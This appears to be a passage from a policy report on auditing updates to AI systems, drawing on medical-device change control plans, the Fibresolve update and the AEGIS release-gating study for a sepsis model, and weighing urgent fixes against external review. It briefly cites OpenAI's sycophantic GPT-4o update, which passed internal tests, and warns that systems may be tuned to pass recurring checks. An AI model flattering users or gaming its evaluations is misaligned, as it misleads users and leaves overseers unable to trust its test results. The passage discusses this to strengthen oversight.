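If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again. The maker has to follow the plan exactly, and anything outside it still needs a new application, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The device must remain safe and effective, and a plan includes requirements for labelling or notifying people of changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A plan doesn't allow a device to learn on its own, take on a new medical purpose or swap its model without restriction, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains.

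A plan specifies in advance which changes count as material, and the regulator reviews those choices. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool would both set its own range of permitted changes and assess whether it had stayed within that range.

#### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, a diagnostic program for lung disease, has already been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developers also had to show that the new version was "non-inferior" to the old one within subgroups of patients, meaning no worse by more than a set margin.

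If each update is compared only with the version before it, small losses can add up. Suppose a plan lets sensitivity for women fall by up to 2 percentage points per update. Five updates could each pass and together lower it by 10 points. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent this kind of decline in its overall results, but its developers compared subgroups only with the previous version. An auditor who reviews a change plan should ask that every update be compared with the version the regulator or auditor first examined.

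#### Why few companies use the plans

Most makers of AI medical devices don't use change control plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a RAPS report on research covering 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices. The FDA published its final guidance on the plans only in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025, so some companies may have been waiting for it.

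Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, suggest a more lasting reason. A plan covers only changes that the maker can anticipate when applying, and makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate them. They add that, in the US, a company's flexibility has depended on what the regulator is willing to accept. One of them works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the objection follows from how the plans work. The similar plans that the European Commission has proposed in its reform of EU medical device law would have the same limit.

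A frontier AI developer could use a change plan for routine updates, promising, for example, that each new filter will pass an agreed set of tests and that an outside auditor will see the results. A new model is much harder to cover, because the developer may not know what it can do until training ends.

### Audits built into the release process

Someone has to apply a change plan at every release, and software can do part of that work. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks each retrained version of a medical model before doctors use it. They did this partly because incident reports don't reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. They cite a review of 943 adverse events reported for AI devices, which found that a slow decline doesn't count as a reportable event.

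AEGIS does the following each time new patient data arrive:

1. It adds the data to the training set and retrains the model.
2. It tests the new model on a fixed set of patients that the model has never trained on.
3. It compares the results with minimum scores and with those of the first version.
4. It measures how far the new patients' data differ from earlier data.
5. It approves the new model, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it.

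Separately, it raises an alarm if the model already in use appears to be at risk. A hospital needs both checks, because rejecting a bad update doesn't help if the current version is failing too.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The fixed test set had 4,067 patients, and the first version had a sensitivity of 0.723. AEGIS approved that version and five more that had trained on ordinary data from one hospital. The researchers then created four problems and one recovery:

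| What the researchers did | Sensitivity of the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval |
| Contaminated the training data with records from another hospital | 0.702 | Clinical review |
| Added 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | Approval, with an alarm about the model in use |
| Added clean data | 0.824 | Approval |
| Added 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Rejection, with an alarm about the model in use |

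The clinical review is the most interesting result. The model's sensitivity of 0.702 was above the minimum of 0.66, but it was 0.021 below the first version's, and the rules allowed a drop of only 0.015. A check against the minimum alone would have missed the decline. The next model's sensitivity was even lower, so the same rule seemingly should have stopped it, but AEGIS approved it, and an auditor reviewing the log would want to know why.

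The researchers designed these problems to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the rules mostly work as intended, but not that AEGIS would catch unplanned problems. In a more realistic test, the researchers drew batches of real patients from the original hospital and from another one, and checked whether AEGIS could distinguish them. With 500 or more patients per batch, it flagged every batch from the other hospital and none from the original. Smaller batches were harder to distinguish, so a small clinic might wait a long time before AEGIS detected a change.

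AEGIS can detect changes in patients' data, but not changes in the outcomes that the same data predict. Suppose a hospital starts treating infections earlier. A patient with a certain temperature and pulse may now be less likely to develop sepsis than the model predicts. The temperatures and pulses look the same as before, so AEGIS would detect no drift. The fixed test set wouldn't help either, because its data come from patients treated before the change.

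The study's thresholds are illustrative, and in practice the developer would probably propose them. An outside auditor could add the most by reviewing the thresholds, periodically replacing part of the test set, and checking a sample of approvals. This would take far less time than auditing every release, and the auditor would not have to rely on the developer's choice of what to measure.

### Delay against oversight

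Developers object that audits can delay useful fixes. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a day and a new filter would stop 90 of them. If the company has to wait three weeks for an auditor, users will receive 1,890 dangerous answers that the filter would have prevented. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* similarly warns that without good change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

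The cost of a new assessment can also discourage companies from improving a system. Freyer and colleagues write that manufacturers often respond to this cost by selling devices with a model that never changes. Such a model gradually becomes less accurate as patients and medical practice change, so a strict rule about updates can leave a hospital with a system that performs worse than it did when the assessors approved it.

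Waiting until after release to audit also has risks. Verma and colleagues point out that the company may be slow to correct the faults the audit reveals, and harm can spread in the meantime.

Auditors answer that automated checks are fast enough for frequent releases but cover only the problems somebody foresaw. OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o, for example, looked good in most of the company's tests. In Schnurr's hospital, the update to the risk program could pass every check in its own change plan and still disrupt the alarm on the ward. Developers will also see the results of the same checks 26 times a year, and may improve those results more than the system.

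The developers' argument is strongest for small, urgent repairs that the company can easily reverse. It is much weaker for a new model or tool, because waiting usually causes users some inconvenience, while an unforeseen fault could do serious damage. Few audits of frontier models could have delayed a repair by three weeks, since outside testers sometimes get only three days.

An audit agreement can let the company release an urgent repair at once, provided that it tells the auditor the same day, keeps the previous version ready to restore and accepts a review within, say, two weeks. The review is still necessary because a filter that blocks instructions for self-harm might also block the number of a crisis line. The company would wait for the auditor before it released a new model, added a new tool or opened the system to a new group of users. The auditor should also count how often the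 company uses the urgent route, because if it did so for 20 of the year's 26 releases, either the product has serious problems or the company is avoiding the audit.
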